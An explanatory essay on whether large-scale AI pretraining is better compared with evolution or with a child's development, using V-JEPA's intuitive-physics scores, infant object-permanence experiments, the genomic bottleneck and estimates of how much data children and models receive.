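# Is large-scale pretraining like evolution or like a child's development?

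## What is pretraining being compared with?

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in making most modern AI systems. A neural network, a program governed by millions or billions of adjustable numbers, works through a huge body of text, images or video and gets better at predicting the parts that are missing or still to come. Engineers then adapt the network to particular jobs. Because the network begins with random numbers and ends with abilities that nobody wrote into it, people compare the process with something in nature, usually the evolution of a species over many generations or the learning of a child over a few years.

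The choice matters when researchers use a network as evidence about infants, as a result from February 2025 shows. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues tested V-JEPA, a network from Meta that learns by filling in missing parts of videos. They trained one version on tutorial clips, including cooking lessons, that would take 15 years to play, then tested it for object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. The test used pairs of clips that matched except for one event. For example, a ball might roll behind a screen and, in one clip, never come out. Five networks trained on the tutorials picked out the impossible clip 85.7% of the time on average, compared with 51.4% for twenty untrained networks and 50% for guessing.

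Infants pass a similar test at about five months. Garrido and colleagues conclude that an understanding of objects doesn't have to be hardwired, since V-JEPA acquired one through a general learning method. But a reader who thinks those 15 years of video stand in for the species' evolutionary past can accept all their numbers and still reject that inference.

### How pretraining works

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The nearest biological equivalent is the synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, though Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024) treat the match as only rough in *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*. The weights are random before training, but the network's design already makes some patterns easier to learn than others. Anything other than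 the data that makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others is called an inductive bias.

Training starts by hiding part of an example. For a language model the hidden part is the next word or word fragment. For V-JEPA it is a block of the picture, masked for the whole length of the clip. The network produces a guess, and a formula turns the distance between the guess and the truth into a single number, the error *L*. An algorithm then works out, for each weight *w*, how much the error would change if that weight went up slightly. This quantity is the gradient, ∂L/∂w. Every weight then moves a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

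new *w* = old *w* − η × ∂L/∂w

The factor η sets the step size. Pretraining consists of repeating this procedure, called gradient descent, over an enormous number of examples, and each step changes very little.

V-JEPA predicts an abstract summary of the hidden part of a clip instead of its pixels. An encoder converts the visible part into a summary, which is a list of numbers, and a predictor uses it to guess the summary of the hidden part. A slowly updated copy of the encoder supplies the true summary, and the error is the total difference between the two lists. The encoder can therefore discard details that nobody could predict and keep what carries over from one moment to the next. This is called self-supervised learning because nobody labels the data.

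When pretraining ends, the weights stay as they are unless the network is trained further. Fine-tuning continues gradient descent on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular task. Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Cusack (2020), in *The Next Big Thing(s) in Unsupervised Machine Learning*, credit pretraining without labels followed by fine-tuning with labels with making deep networks trainable in the mid-2000s. In reinforcement learning, the network acts and receives rewards, and training adjusts the weights to favour actions that earned more. In-context learning doesn't change the weights. A trained model picks up a pattern from its current input, such as a few worked examples, and applies it to the rest of that input. V-JEPA was not fine-tuned for the physics tests, and its weights stayed fixed during them.

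### What happens in biology

Several processes shape living things, compared with one for the network. One of them, selection, acts on populations. Individuals differ in their DNA, some leave more offspring than others, and the genome of the species changes over generations. What an animal learns in its lifetime does not change the DNA sequence it passes on.

The genome, in turn, guides the growth of a brain rather than containing one. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, reports that over 90% of human genes are active in the brain's development, and that processes such as cell migration and the steering of nerve fibres build a rich first draft of the brain before experience affects it. The basic structure of the newborn brain appears even when no signals pass across the synapses. Marcus calls this prewiring. Experience then changes the draft, which he calls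 rewiring, and he considers the evidence for both overwhelming.

Growth and experience overlap, which complicates the comparison with a network. Before birth, when there is nothing yet to see, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina and help to organise the visual system. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke points to recordings from fetal mice in which such activity resembles the flow of images across the eye of a moving animal (Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*). *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) criticises the usual comparisons because machine-learning systems have no prenatal phase, so brains and networks differ in their first training data as well as in any differences in how they learn.

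A human brain is already well developed at birth. According to Cusack and colleagues, most structures have finished producing nerve cells and extending their long fibres, and scans show a layout of connections much like an adult's. Many synapses, and a lot of the insulation that speeds up signals along the fibres, still form during the first year. A network with random weights has had no comparable development. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) calls this the *tabula rasa* problem, meaning that artificial networks, unlike brains, often begin as blank slates.

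### Nativists, empiricists and core knowledge

The question of how much a newborn already knows is far older than pretraining. Cain's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, distinguishes nativists from empiricists by where they think a body of concepts or knowledge comes from. Nativists think it is part of the individual's initial state or develops from that state without needing outside input, while empiricists think the individual acquires it through experience, mainly by learning. Plato leaned toward nativism, and John Locke, who compared the mind to white paper, leaned toward empiricism.

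Hardly anyone now holds either view in its pure form. Nativists accept that children learn, and empiricists accept that learning needs some innate machinery, so they disagree about how much there is and how specialised it is. Marcus writes this as cognition = *f*(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*), where *a* is innate algorithms, *r* is innate formats of representation, *k* is innate knowledge and *e* is experience. For a true blank slate, *r* and *k* would be zero and *a* would be close to zero. Marcus adds that Yann LeCun, in a debate with him in 2017, seemed to want all three innate terms as small as possible. LeCun is one of the researchers behind the V-JEPA tests, whose conclusion about hardwiring continues an existing argument.

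The meaning of "innate" is disputed, but for most of this debate it is enough to call a trait innate if an individual has it without learning it from its own experience.

The nativist position that matters most for object permanence is the core knowledge hypothesis. Spelke argues that children learn so fast because they start with at least six specialised systems, for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. She places these systems between perception and belief, because they work from birth, automatically and without awareness, as perception does, but deal with things nobody can see directly, as beliefs do, such as the solidity of an object no one has touched. She also thinks they evolved long ago, because distantly related animals seem to share them. Other versions of the hypothesis have fewer systems; Cain reports that Susan Carey counts three.

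Two of the arguments Cain sets out for this view are simple. First, learning takes time and can be dangerous, so when survival depends on a feature of the world that has stayed constant throughout evolution, selection would favour creatures that do not have to learn it. Second, if a child knows something before it could have had the experiences needed to learn it, the child must have got that knowledge some other way. (Philosophers call this the poverty of the stimulus.) Empiricists usually reply that a theory with one source of knowledge is simpler than a theory with two. Cain is not convinced, and notes that the rest of the body consists of specialised evolved parts and that spiders do not learn to spin webs. Experiments can test only the second argument, by finding out how early the knowledge appears.

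### The drawbridge experiment

For a long time, the accepted view was that infants are about nine months old when they begin to understand that hidden objects still exist. The psychologist Jean Piaget had noticed that younger infants who watch someone cover a toy with a cloth do not try to lift the cloth, and he inferred that for them the toy no longer existed. Another explanation is that they cannot yet combine two actions, lifting the cloth and then reaching for the toy. To separate the two explanations, researchers needed a test that did not require infants to use their hands.

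Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, used looking. Infants tend to look longer at what is new or surprising, so an experimenter can show a possible event and an impossible one and time the difference. This is the violation-of-expectation test. Their subjects were 21 infants with a mean age of 5 months and 12 days. Each sat on a parent's lap and watched a wooden screen, hinged to the floor, swing back and forth through a half circle like a drawbridge, until the infant's looking time had dropped by at least half. The experimenters then stood a bright yellow box behind the screen. In the possible event the screen rose, hid the box, stopped at 120 degrees where it touched it, and came back down. In the impossible event it carried on through the full 180 degrees, as though the box had gone, and on its return the box was standing there untouched.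 (A one-way mirror and a second, identical screen made the trick work.)

The infants had already grown bored with the 180-degree swing. If they had forgotten the box once it disappeared, they should have looked longer at the shorter, possible swing, because it was new to them. Instead they looked longer at the impossible 180-degree swing, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.0004). In a control experiment with 22 other infants, the box stood to one side, out of the screen's path, and the infants showed no overall preference for either swing. Those who saw the 180-degree swing first did look longer at it, but only on the first pair of trials.

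Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, repeated the test with younger groups. The four-and-a-half-month-olds passed, but among the three-and-a-half-month-olds, only those who had quickly lost interest in the moving screen passed. She tested younger infants partly because the age at which they have object permanence limits the possible explanations for it. Piaget explained it by the coordination of actions, which develops months too late to account for these results.

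The infants in the drawbridge study were three and a half months old, though, so they could have learned about objects from the many waking hours they had spent looking at them. To argue that the knowledge is there from the start, Spelke relies on studies of newborns and of newly hatched chicks, whose visual experience researchers can control completely.

Researchers also disagree about what the looking means. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, habituated 36 infants to one of three screen events, including the impossible one, and then showed all of them every event plus a new one. They concluded that preferences for the novel and the familiar explained the looking times, without assuming that the infants believed anything about a hidden box. Spelke, answering a different set of sceptics about looking-time studies in her *Response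 to commentaries on What Babies Know* (2024), says that experiments on infants' reaching corroborate all the findings about objects that she cites, and that studies of animals that walk soon after birth also support many of her book's findings. This is a good defence of the general claim, but it gives less support to the drawbridge result in particular.

The machine version of the test uses prediction error instead of looking time. V-JEPA takes in the first frames of a clip, predicts its own summary of the frames that follow, and compares the prediction with what comes. The clip with the larger error counts as more surprising. Garrido and colleagues chose the number of earlier frames that gave the best score for each model and property, so their figures are best cases.

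A network can also pass an object-permanence test without matching the infants in the 1985 drawbridge experiment. The drawbridge task requires knowing both that the hidden box is still there and that one solid thing cannot pass through another. V-JEPA did well on object permanence, but it showed no reliable advantage over untrained networks in either of the two benchmarks for which Garrido and colleagues report solidity results. They suggest that the network processes too few frames per second, or that collisions and contacts are too rare in its training videos.

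### Where the newborn goes

The disagreement over V-JEPA is about which point in training corresponds to birth. On the evolution reading, pretraining corresponds to evolution and the trained network to a newborn. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, took this view in October 2025 in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, where he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he calls pretraining "crappy evolution". He meant that it is the practical way to reach a starting point for further learning that already has a lot built in. Patel objected that DNA is far too small to specify every synapse, whereas a model's weights correspond to the finished brain.

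The development reading compares pretraining to a child's own learning, and the untrained network, with its random weights, to a newborn. Cusack and colleagues defend a version of this. They propose that human babies, who are helpless for an unusually long time, spend that time learning the way a network does in pretraining, from raw sensory input, before they have the words or movements to do much with what they learn. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues had already identified the first 12 months as the stretch of human life most like machine learning without labels.

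Researchers can collect data without first deciding whether pretraining is like evolution or like a child's development. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, a brain-imaging study from 2026, compared two-month-olds' responses to 36 images with those of untrained and fully trained networks.

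## How does a comparison with infants change when the analogy changes?

The V-JEPA scores published by Garrido and colleagues have different implications for infants depending on which point in the model's training represents birth. They weaken the case for innate knowledge of objects if pretraining is like a child's development, but fit that case well if it is like evolution.

### The test and the scores

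V-JEPA never answers a question about physics. The researchers play it a clip and measure how far its predictions miss. They take a short window of frames, about two seconds long in one of the tests. From the first few frames, V-JEPA predicts its summary of the rest. The surprise at time *t* is the distance between that prediction and the actual summary:

*S*(*t*) = Σ | predicted summary − actual summary |

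The Σ means that the researchers add up the differences between matching entries in the two lists of numbers, ignoring minus signs. They then move the window forward two frames and repeat. A clip's score is the average of its surprises.

In the object-permanence clips of the IntPhys benchmark, the average surprise was about 0.57 for impossible events and 0.56 for possible ones, a smaller gap than the differences among clips of the same kind. Pairing an impossible clip with a possible one cancels most of this variation, because both clips contain the same objects in the same setting. Without pairs the task is much harder. On a larger IntPhys test set with private answers, the biggest V-JEPA network chose wrongly in 0.28% of object-permanence pairs, while its error on single clips, by a slightly different measure, was 19.2%. Adults recruited online got 12.5% of the pairs wrong and had an error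 of 24% on single clips.

That network had trained on about two million videos: the tutorials, ten-second clips of activities such as kayaking, and short clips of movements such as throwing something. It chose correctly in 98% of the pairs in IntPhys, 66% in GRASP (a larger set of simulated scenes), and 62% in InfLevel-lab (a set of filmed scenes). Untrained networks scored close to 50% on most properties, though flaws in GRASP let them reach 58.4% on one. A similar network that predicts raw pixels and two large language models that also accept video did only slightly better than the untrained networks.

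V-JEPA does best on events involving a single object, such as whether it vanishes, jumps or changes shape. It does badly when objects interact. The networks from the tutorial experiment failed on solidity, and they did not reliably beat untrained ones on collision in GRASP, where the impossible clip shows an object staying still after another hits it. They did not reliably do so on gravity in InfLevel-lab either, but the gravity and solidity clips there require remembering an earlier scene, such as one that shows whether a cup has a bottom, and V-JEPA takes in only a few seconds at a time.

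Both readings assume that a high score reflects some grasp of objects, and two studies from November 2026 show that it may not. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, rendered a ball dropping towards either a solid platform or a hole. In one version of each scene the ball stopped at the height of the platform, and in the other it kept falling. V-JEPA 2, Meta's successor to V-JEPA, had a larger average error when the ball stopped, which is correct over the hole but wrong over the platform. The error depended on how the ball moved, regardless of what was beneath it. This test concerns solidity and support, and V-JEPA was already weak on solidity, so the result doesn't undermine the object-permanence scores, but it is a good reason to distrust an average taken over a whole clip.

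Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, measured the error only at the place and time where the impossible event became visible, and compared the result with the usual score, which averages over the whole clip. For a small V-JEPA that they had trained on video from children's head-mounted cameras, the two methods disagreed on 28.7% of the pairs. A V-JEPA of the same size as the 98% network, trained on the same mix of videos, held up better. Its accuracy on continuity, the principle that objects do not teleport, rose from about 68% to 73% when only the relevant patches counted. The large network's error therefore seems at least partly related to the violation.

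### If the untrained network is the newborn

Garrido and colleagues conclude that an understanding of intuitive physics "does not require hardwired core knowledge". On the development reading, the argument runs like this:

1. The untrained network corresponds to a newborn, and its scores near chance show that it has no knowledge of objects.
2. Training applies a general method, predicting the hidden parts of ordinary videos, with nothing in it designed for objects.
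3. The trained network passes tests of object permanence, continuity and shape constancy.
4. So a learner that starts without knowledge of objects can acquire it by watching.

V-JEPA is an existence proof, a single example that shows something is possible. It challenges a common reason for believing in core knowledge, that such knowledge is too difficult to learn from experience alone. Berke and Jara-Ettinger's *Core knowledge, visual illusions, and the discovery of the self* gives this as one of two standard explanations for why humans would have evolved core knowledge. The other is that core knowledge makes the rest of learning manageable. In Quanta Magazine's *How One AI Model Creates a Physical Intuition of Its Environment* (2025), Micha Heilbron, a cognitive scientist at the University of Amsterdam, found it compelling that the result shows intuitive physics to be "learnable in the first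 place".

A network that learns an ability without having it built in shows that this is possible, but not that infants learn it the same way. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) makes this point about face recognition. The human brain has a region specialised for faces, which seems a good candidate for innate wiring, yet a general vision network trained to recognise both faces and objects developed a similar specialisation on its own. This suggests a new hypothesis, that the brain's specialisation also comes from learning, but it could still be innate.

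Garrido and colleagues also make a narrower claim, that deep learning systems don't need core knowledge to understand intuitive physics. That claim follows from their scores without any analogy, but extending it to infants requires treating the untrained network as a newborn.

A sceptic can also question the word "general". Predicting summaries worked and predicting pixels hardly did, so the researchers' choice of what to predict is an inductive bias, and evolution would have had to give infants something equivalent. But this bias applies to any video, with or without objects in it, and empiricists have always accepted that newborns have general learning machinery of this sort.

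An earlier existence proof used a model with much more built in. Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, gave their model, PLATO, video frames already divided into separate objects, with labels that identified each object from one frame to the next. PLATO had to learn only how objects move and interact. The part that learned this needed only 28 hours of simulated video to show reliable surprise at impossible events, and showed none before training. With no extra training, PLATO also passed two computer versions of the drawbridge test, with accuracies of 97% and 79%. Matched models that took in each scene as a whole did much worse.

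Piloto and colleagues called PLATO a proof of concept that a system can learn some physical concepts from vision if it already has representations of objects. Many nativists would accept that. Susan Hespos, a psychologist who co-wrote a commentary on the study, told Scientific American that people have innate knowledge, and praised PLATO for following developmental science closely. V-JEPA matters more to the dispute because it learned from videos that had not been divided into objects.

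### If the trained network is the newborn

If pretraining is like evolution, the network's own experience begins only when pretraining ends. V-JEPA picked out the impossible events without practice on the test clips. On this reading, it had knowledge of objects that did not come from its own experience, as a nativist expects of a newborn.

Spelke defines a cognitive system as innate if it is present and working at the infant's first effective encounters with the things it applies to. If pretraining is like evolution, V-JEPA's first such encounters are the test clips, so its object permanence is innate. If pretraining is like development, they are the opening clips of training, when the network still performed at chance, so its object permanence is learned.

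The right comparison for this trained newborn is an animal that has never seen an object disappear and come back. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one for four days in a chamber whose walls displayed a single moving object that was never hidden. Young chicks imprint, meaning they attach themselves to an object they see early in life and try to stay near it, so the researchers could infer where a chick expected the object to be from where it went. From the fifth day on, the object moved behind one of two screens and stayed there for two minutes. All eight chicks spent more time beside the correct screen during the first minute. In a harder version, a screen moved to cover the object and then carried it away, and seven of the eight still chose correctly.

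The two readings disagree about nearly every step in a comparison between V-JEPA and an infant:

| | Evolution reading | Development reading |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as the newborn | The trained network, before any further learning | The network with random weights |
| Fair data budget | No obvious limit on pretraining; a limit applies to whatever the network learns afterwards | What an infant has seen by the age at which it passes the test |
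| What an untrained network's failure shows | Nothing about newborns, since this network has no evolutionary past | That knowledge of objects came from training |
| What a trained network's success shows | That a long process of optimisation can produce a newborn with knowledge of objects | That a general learner can acquire the knowledge from video |
| What a trained network's failure shows | That pretraining was a poor substitute for evolution, or that newborns lack the ability too | That this method and these videos are not enough |
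| Whom to compare | Newborns, and animals raised without the relevant experience | Infants at several ages, with known amounts of experience |

The row on failure already applies to published results. V-JEPA 2 scored only slightly above chance on IntPhys 2, a harder benchmark with moving cameras and more realistic scenes. Garrido told Quanta Magazine that one reason was the network's memory, which covers a few seconds. Later work found slightly more by examining the networks' internal representations instead of their prediction errors. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on the representations of V-JEPA 2 and several other video models reached about 55% to 68%. If pretraining is like a child's development, these scores count against the idea that watching is enough, at least with these methods. They are less of a problem if pretraining is like evolution,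 because few people would expect a newborn to follow a hidden object through a moving shot.

If pretraining is like a child's development, an untrained network may be a poor match for a newborn. Wood and colleagues point out that the waves of activity in the retina before birth are compact patches that travel along connected paths, so the first data a visual system receives already resemble objects. A network with random weights has received nothing like this, and *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* criticizes the usual comparisons for this reason. If this criticism is fair, an untrained V-JEPA that performs at chance resembles an animal well before birth, and we can learn little about babies from its failure.

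### Does the existence proof need a child's data?

The effect of changing the analogy depends on which nativist claim the comparison is meant to refute. The strongest claim is that no amount of watching could teach object permanence. A model that learned it from 15 years of cooking and repair videos would refute this claim as well as one trained on what an infant sees. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes an equivalent claim about grammar and treats large language models as an "empiricist existence proof" against it.

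A more modest claim is that infants cannot learn object permanence from what they see in the time they have. Piloto and colleagues cite experiments in which infants of two and a half months looked longer at an object that seemed to jump from one screen to another, so infants would have to learn it in about eleven weeks. For this claim, the amount and kind of video matter, and so does the number of times the learner sees it.

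One result from Garrido and colleagues seems to help the comparison with infants. When they cut the tutorial videos to 0.1% of the original set, or 128 hours of unique video, accuracy stayed above 70% on every property in IntPhys. But they kept the total amount of training fixed, so the network still processed the equivalent of 30 years of video (about 26 by the figures in their methods section), repeating the 128 hours roughly 2,000 times. An infant sees each moment once, though its brain may process the memory again afterwards.

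The experiment therefore shows that a few days of varied video contain enough information to learn object permanence, but it does not show that a learner could extract that information in a few days. A nativist can reply that innate structure is what lets infants learn without thousands of repetitions. Heilbron, who praised V-JEPA, also observed that babies need little exposure to learn intuitive physics.

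The kind of video is another problem. Networks trained only on the short clips of hand movements stayed almost at chance, so V-JEPA does not learn about objects from just any footage of them. Garrido and colleagues suggested trying videos that resemble what infants see. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) did so in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, and their network scored 50% on IntPhys 2, where V-JEPA 2 scored only 52%.

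The existence proof is therefore strongest against the claim that core knowledge is unlearnable, which nativists don't need to make. Cain argues for core knowledge from natural selection and from how early the knowledge appears, and neither argument depends on that claim. A network that learns object permanence from 30 years of viewing doesn't affect either argument. It would do so only if researchers reduced the viewing to an amount an infant could manage.

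### Could any model result count against nativism?

No test result seems to count against nativism if pretraining is like evolution. If the trained network passes, a nativist can say that a newborn should pass too. If it fails, the nativist can say that pretraining imitated evolution badly, perhaps because it used the wrong videos or too few of them.

This protection has a price, which a little probability makes clear. Let *N* be the claim that infants are born with object permanence, and *R* the result that V-JEPA passes the test. Then *R* supports *N* only if *R* is more likely when *N* is true than when it is false:

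P(*R* | *N*) / P(*R* | not *N*) > 1

V-JEPA's score depends on its training videos and learning method. If pretraining stands for evolution, the score would have been 98% whether babies are born with object permanence or learn it at eight weeks. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the result is not evidence for or against nativism.

The development reading gives a slightly different answer for anyone who doubted that a general learner could get object permanence from watching. If infants do learn it, it must be learnable, which makes V-JEPA's success more likely. The ratio then falls below 1, and the result counts somewhat against *N*. How far it falls depends on how closely V-JEPA's training resembles an infant's, which is why the 30 years of repetition matter so much. Readers who never doubted that object permanence was learnable should hardly change their view.

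Nativism itself can still be refuted, because it is a claim about animals and infants. Spelke presents her definition of innateness as an invitation to research, particularly on animals whose experience researchers control from birth. If the chicks in Wood and colleagues' experiment had wandered between the two screens at random, that would have been evidence against nativism.

Their second experiment gave chicks evidence against object permanence. Four chicks grew up watching an object that always went behind one screen and came out from behind the other, which no continuous path would allow. They saw this thousands of times and never saw the normal version. When the object then went behind a screen and stayed hidden, all four spent more time by that screen, as did four chicks raised with normal events. The sample is small, and experience matters in other ways. Chicks that see an object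 jump about in plain view develop impaired object permanence.

The same experiment could count against the evolution reading. Researchers could train an already trained V-JEPA further on clips in which hidden objects always reappear in the wrong place. If its surprise at these events soon faded, it would lack the resistance to contrary experience that newly hatched chicks show and that the analogy requires. Wood and colleagues suspect that this resistance comes partly from critical periods, stretches of early development after which some circuits stop changing. Gradient descent has no such period unless engineers add one, so the weights would keep changing as long as training on the clips continued.

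## How much data and stored information are involved on each side?

If pretraining is like evolution, the trained network corresponds to a newborn, and its weights should hold no more information than a genome could supply. If pretraining is like a child's development, the untrained network corresponds to the newborn, and the training data should be about as large as what a child takes in. Many of the estimates are rough, and a different assumption could shift some of them by a factor of two or three, but most of the gaps between networks and humans are much larger than that.

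### The genome and the brain

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each position holds one of four letters, which takes two bits to record, so the whole sequence comes to 6.2 billion bits, or just under 0.8 gigabytes. Patel gave a figure of three gigabytes in the Karpathy interview, probably because he was counting a full byte (eight bits) per base pair.

A list of the brain's connections would take up far more room. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, starts from about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 1,000 synapses each, or roughly 10¹⁴ synapses. To record where one connection goes, you have to pick out one neuron among 10¹¹, which takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits. So the full list needs

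10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

Listing the brain's connections would take about 460 terabytes, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold, without recording how strong each one is. Zador says the gap is at least six orders of magnitude (a factor of a million), which is slightly more than his own figures give. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate five to six orders of magnitude for the cortex alone. Both papers call this gap the genomic bottleneck.

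A small animal's genome can be large enough to specify all of its wiring. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table with one bit for every possible connection between them needs only about 91,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold around 200 million. The wiring is largely the same from one worm to the next.

The human genome also has to build the rest of the body, and much of its sequence may be close to random. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) reports that at least 7% of it is under purifying selection, meaning that small changes there tend to reduce an individual's chances of reproducing. Counting two bits for each of those positions gives 49 megabytes. But Peck and Waxman don't trust this method. In one standard model of evolution, where every position alters the effect of every other, a genome of five million positions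 stops evolving after about 17 beneficial mutations. Any single change would then be harmful, so the method gives ten million bits, although selection has altered almost nothing.

The method can also miss information. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) points out that stretches of DNA with no detectable selection could hold considerable information, spread thinly over many positions. The only firm upper limit is the 0.8 gigabytes.

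### What the bottleneck rules out

The genome is too small to list which neuron connects to which, but it can still encode inherited structure, because a short rule can lay out a very large network. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size. Real development uses richer rules. Molecular markers on cell surfaces help growing fibres find their targets, and many brain regions repeat one module, which the genome needs to describe only once. The genome can also encode learning rules, which are compact descriptions of how synapses change with experience.

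It is less clear whether rules this short can carry specific knowledge. Shuvaev and colleagues note that repeated modules explain a good deal about the visual system but not a spider's ability to build a web or a rat's fear of the smell of foxes. Yet animals do inherit such knowledge. Zador describes closely related species of deer mice that dig burrows of very different length and complexity. Pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents, so the difference must be in the genome in some compressed form. Shuvaev and colleagues also compressed trained networks into a much smaller artificial "genome" while preserving most of their ability.

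The core knowledge hypothesis is therefore compatible with the bottleneck. It needs a compact prior, such as a tendency to treat surfaces that move together as one object that continues to exist, and such a prior might take very little information to encode. Empiricists who cite the bottleneck against innate knowledge are addressing the number of connections, but the dispute is about what the connections do.

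The genome can't specify everything the brain stores, but it doesn't follow that the rest, more than 99.99%, is learned. For example, a rule telling each neuron to connect to 1,000 others nearby, chosen at random, would set up all 10¹⁴ connections without any input from experience. The genome could encode that rule in a few bits.

The bottleneck is a bigger problem for the comparison with evolution. One version of Llama 3, a language model Meta released in 2024, has 70 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they take up 140 gigabytes, about 180 times the capacity of the human genome. Engineers who reuse a trained network for a new task usually copy all or most of its connections, but Zador points out that animals pass much less to their offspring. Our genome could have been larger, since a lungfish's is more than 40 times its size. Zador suggests that a small genome may be "a feature rather than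 a bug" because generic wiring rules are more likely to work in new situations.

### Words heard and hours watched

If pretraining is like a child's development, the training data should be compared with what a child takes in. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses an estimate that children hear about 13,000 words a day, or 19 million in their first four years. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, gives 100,000 to 1 million words a month, with an approximate upper bound of 30 to 40 million by age three. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), a report on a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, gives a total of 24 to 84 million by age 12. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives about 350 million for college-age students.

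According to Patel, Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one.

| Age | Words heard | Llama 3's tokens per word heard |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 30–40 million at most | at least 375,000–500,000 |
| 4 years | 19 million | 790,000 |
| 12 years | 24–84 million | 180,000–625,000 |
| College age | 350 million | 43,000 |

The four-year figure is lower than the three-year figure because it is an average, while the three-year figure is an upper bound. If a token is about three quarters of an English word, each ratio shrinks by a quarter, which hardly matters. At 13,000 words a day, a listener would need more than two million years to hear as many words as Llama 3 was trained on.

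Some of this gap may arise because the comparison counts only words. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* repeats a warning that people encounter language in a rich context, while a language model gets only the text. A child who hears "cup" is often looking at one. But Frank also found that children learn words faster and faster as their input accumulates, whereas language models, even those trained on speech to children, get a constant proportional return on extra data. He proposes the children's growing efficiency as one possible explanation for the gap.

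The gap is smaller for vision. If an infant averages ten waking hours a day over its first six months, it will have been awake for about 1,200 hours by four months and 1,800 by six. Su and colleagues count over 1.73 million hours of video in V-JEPA 2's training set, about 1,400 times the four-month total and nearly 1,000 times the six-month total. With eight waking hours a day, the ratios would be about 1,800 and 1,200.

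A model can train on less unique video than an infant sees. A V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of video, no more than an infant sees in about 13 days, still passed the IntPhys tests. Its weakness as a model of infants is that it was trained on the same footage repeatedly. For language, the quantity of data is therefore a serious objection to comparing pretraining with a child's development, but for knowledge of objects the objection is much weaker.

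### What selection can add to a genome

The evolution reading offers an explanation of the language gap, which is that a child can manage with few words because its ancestors heard so many. Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, puts a number on this. He imagines an unbroken line of parents and children over the last 100,000 years, roughly since people began to behave like modern humans, each hearing 20,000 words a day:

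20,000 words × 365 days × 100,000 years = 730 billion words

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, trained on about 300 billion tokens, and Grimmer calls it a remarkable coincidence that language models took off just as they reached this scale. The match with evolution's total is loose, though. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, 20 times Grimmer's total for one line of descent. Counting a whole breeding population of about 10,000 people instead would raise evolution's total to more than seven quadrillion words.

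The bigger difficulty is that the words an ancestor heard could alter the genome only by affecting how many children that ancestor had. At 25 years per generation, Grimmer's line has 4,000 generations, each hearing about 180 million words. How much could selection have added to the genome in that time?

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a very low limit, which he first derived in 1995, on how fast evolution can add information. If each pair of parents has *N* offspring on average, the information expressed in a species' bodies and behaviour can grow in the long run by no more than about log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation. With four offspring per pair, two of whom replace their parents, the limit is one bit, which the brain shares with the rest of the body. For illustration, Worden allows the brain a tenth of a bit per generation. Over the roughly 100 million generations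 since animals first had complex brains, this adds up to ten million bits, a little over a megabyte, which he takes as an approximate upper limit on the information in any animal brain's design.

The physicist David MacKay had reached a much higher limit in 1999 and repeated it in a 2003 textbook. In his model, as Worden describes it, a genome is a string of *G* bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Parents' genomes mix, the population doubles, and the less fit half dies. Mixing makes the children's scores vary by on the order of √*G*, so removing the lower half raises the average by about that much. Without mixing, the gain is only about one bit. If the human genome holds 10⁸ useful bits, Worden's round figure, the gain with mixing is on the order of 10,000 bits per generation.

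Worden rejects the assumption that good bits simply add up. Many processes in a cell are chains of reactions, each with its own enzyme, and one broken enzyme can stop the whole chain. This is a reasonable objection to MacKay's model, but it doesn't rescue the one-bit limit. Hledík and colleagues proved a more general bound:

information gained per generation ≤ *k* × *N* × *C*

Here *N* is the size of the population, *k* is 2 for sexual reproduction and 1 for asexual, and *C* measures, in bits, how unequal individuals' chances of reproducing are. The population size makes this bound far looser than Worden's. Strong selection on one gene variant can gain as little as one bit per unit of *C*, because much of the selection goes into making the variant spread quickly, which leaves no trace in the final genome. Weak selection across many variants can gain up to *N* bits per unit of *C*. According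 to Hledík and colleagues, the early limits were so strict because their derivations left out the role of chance.

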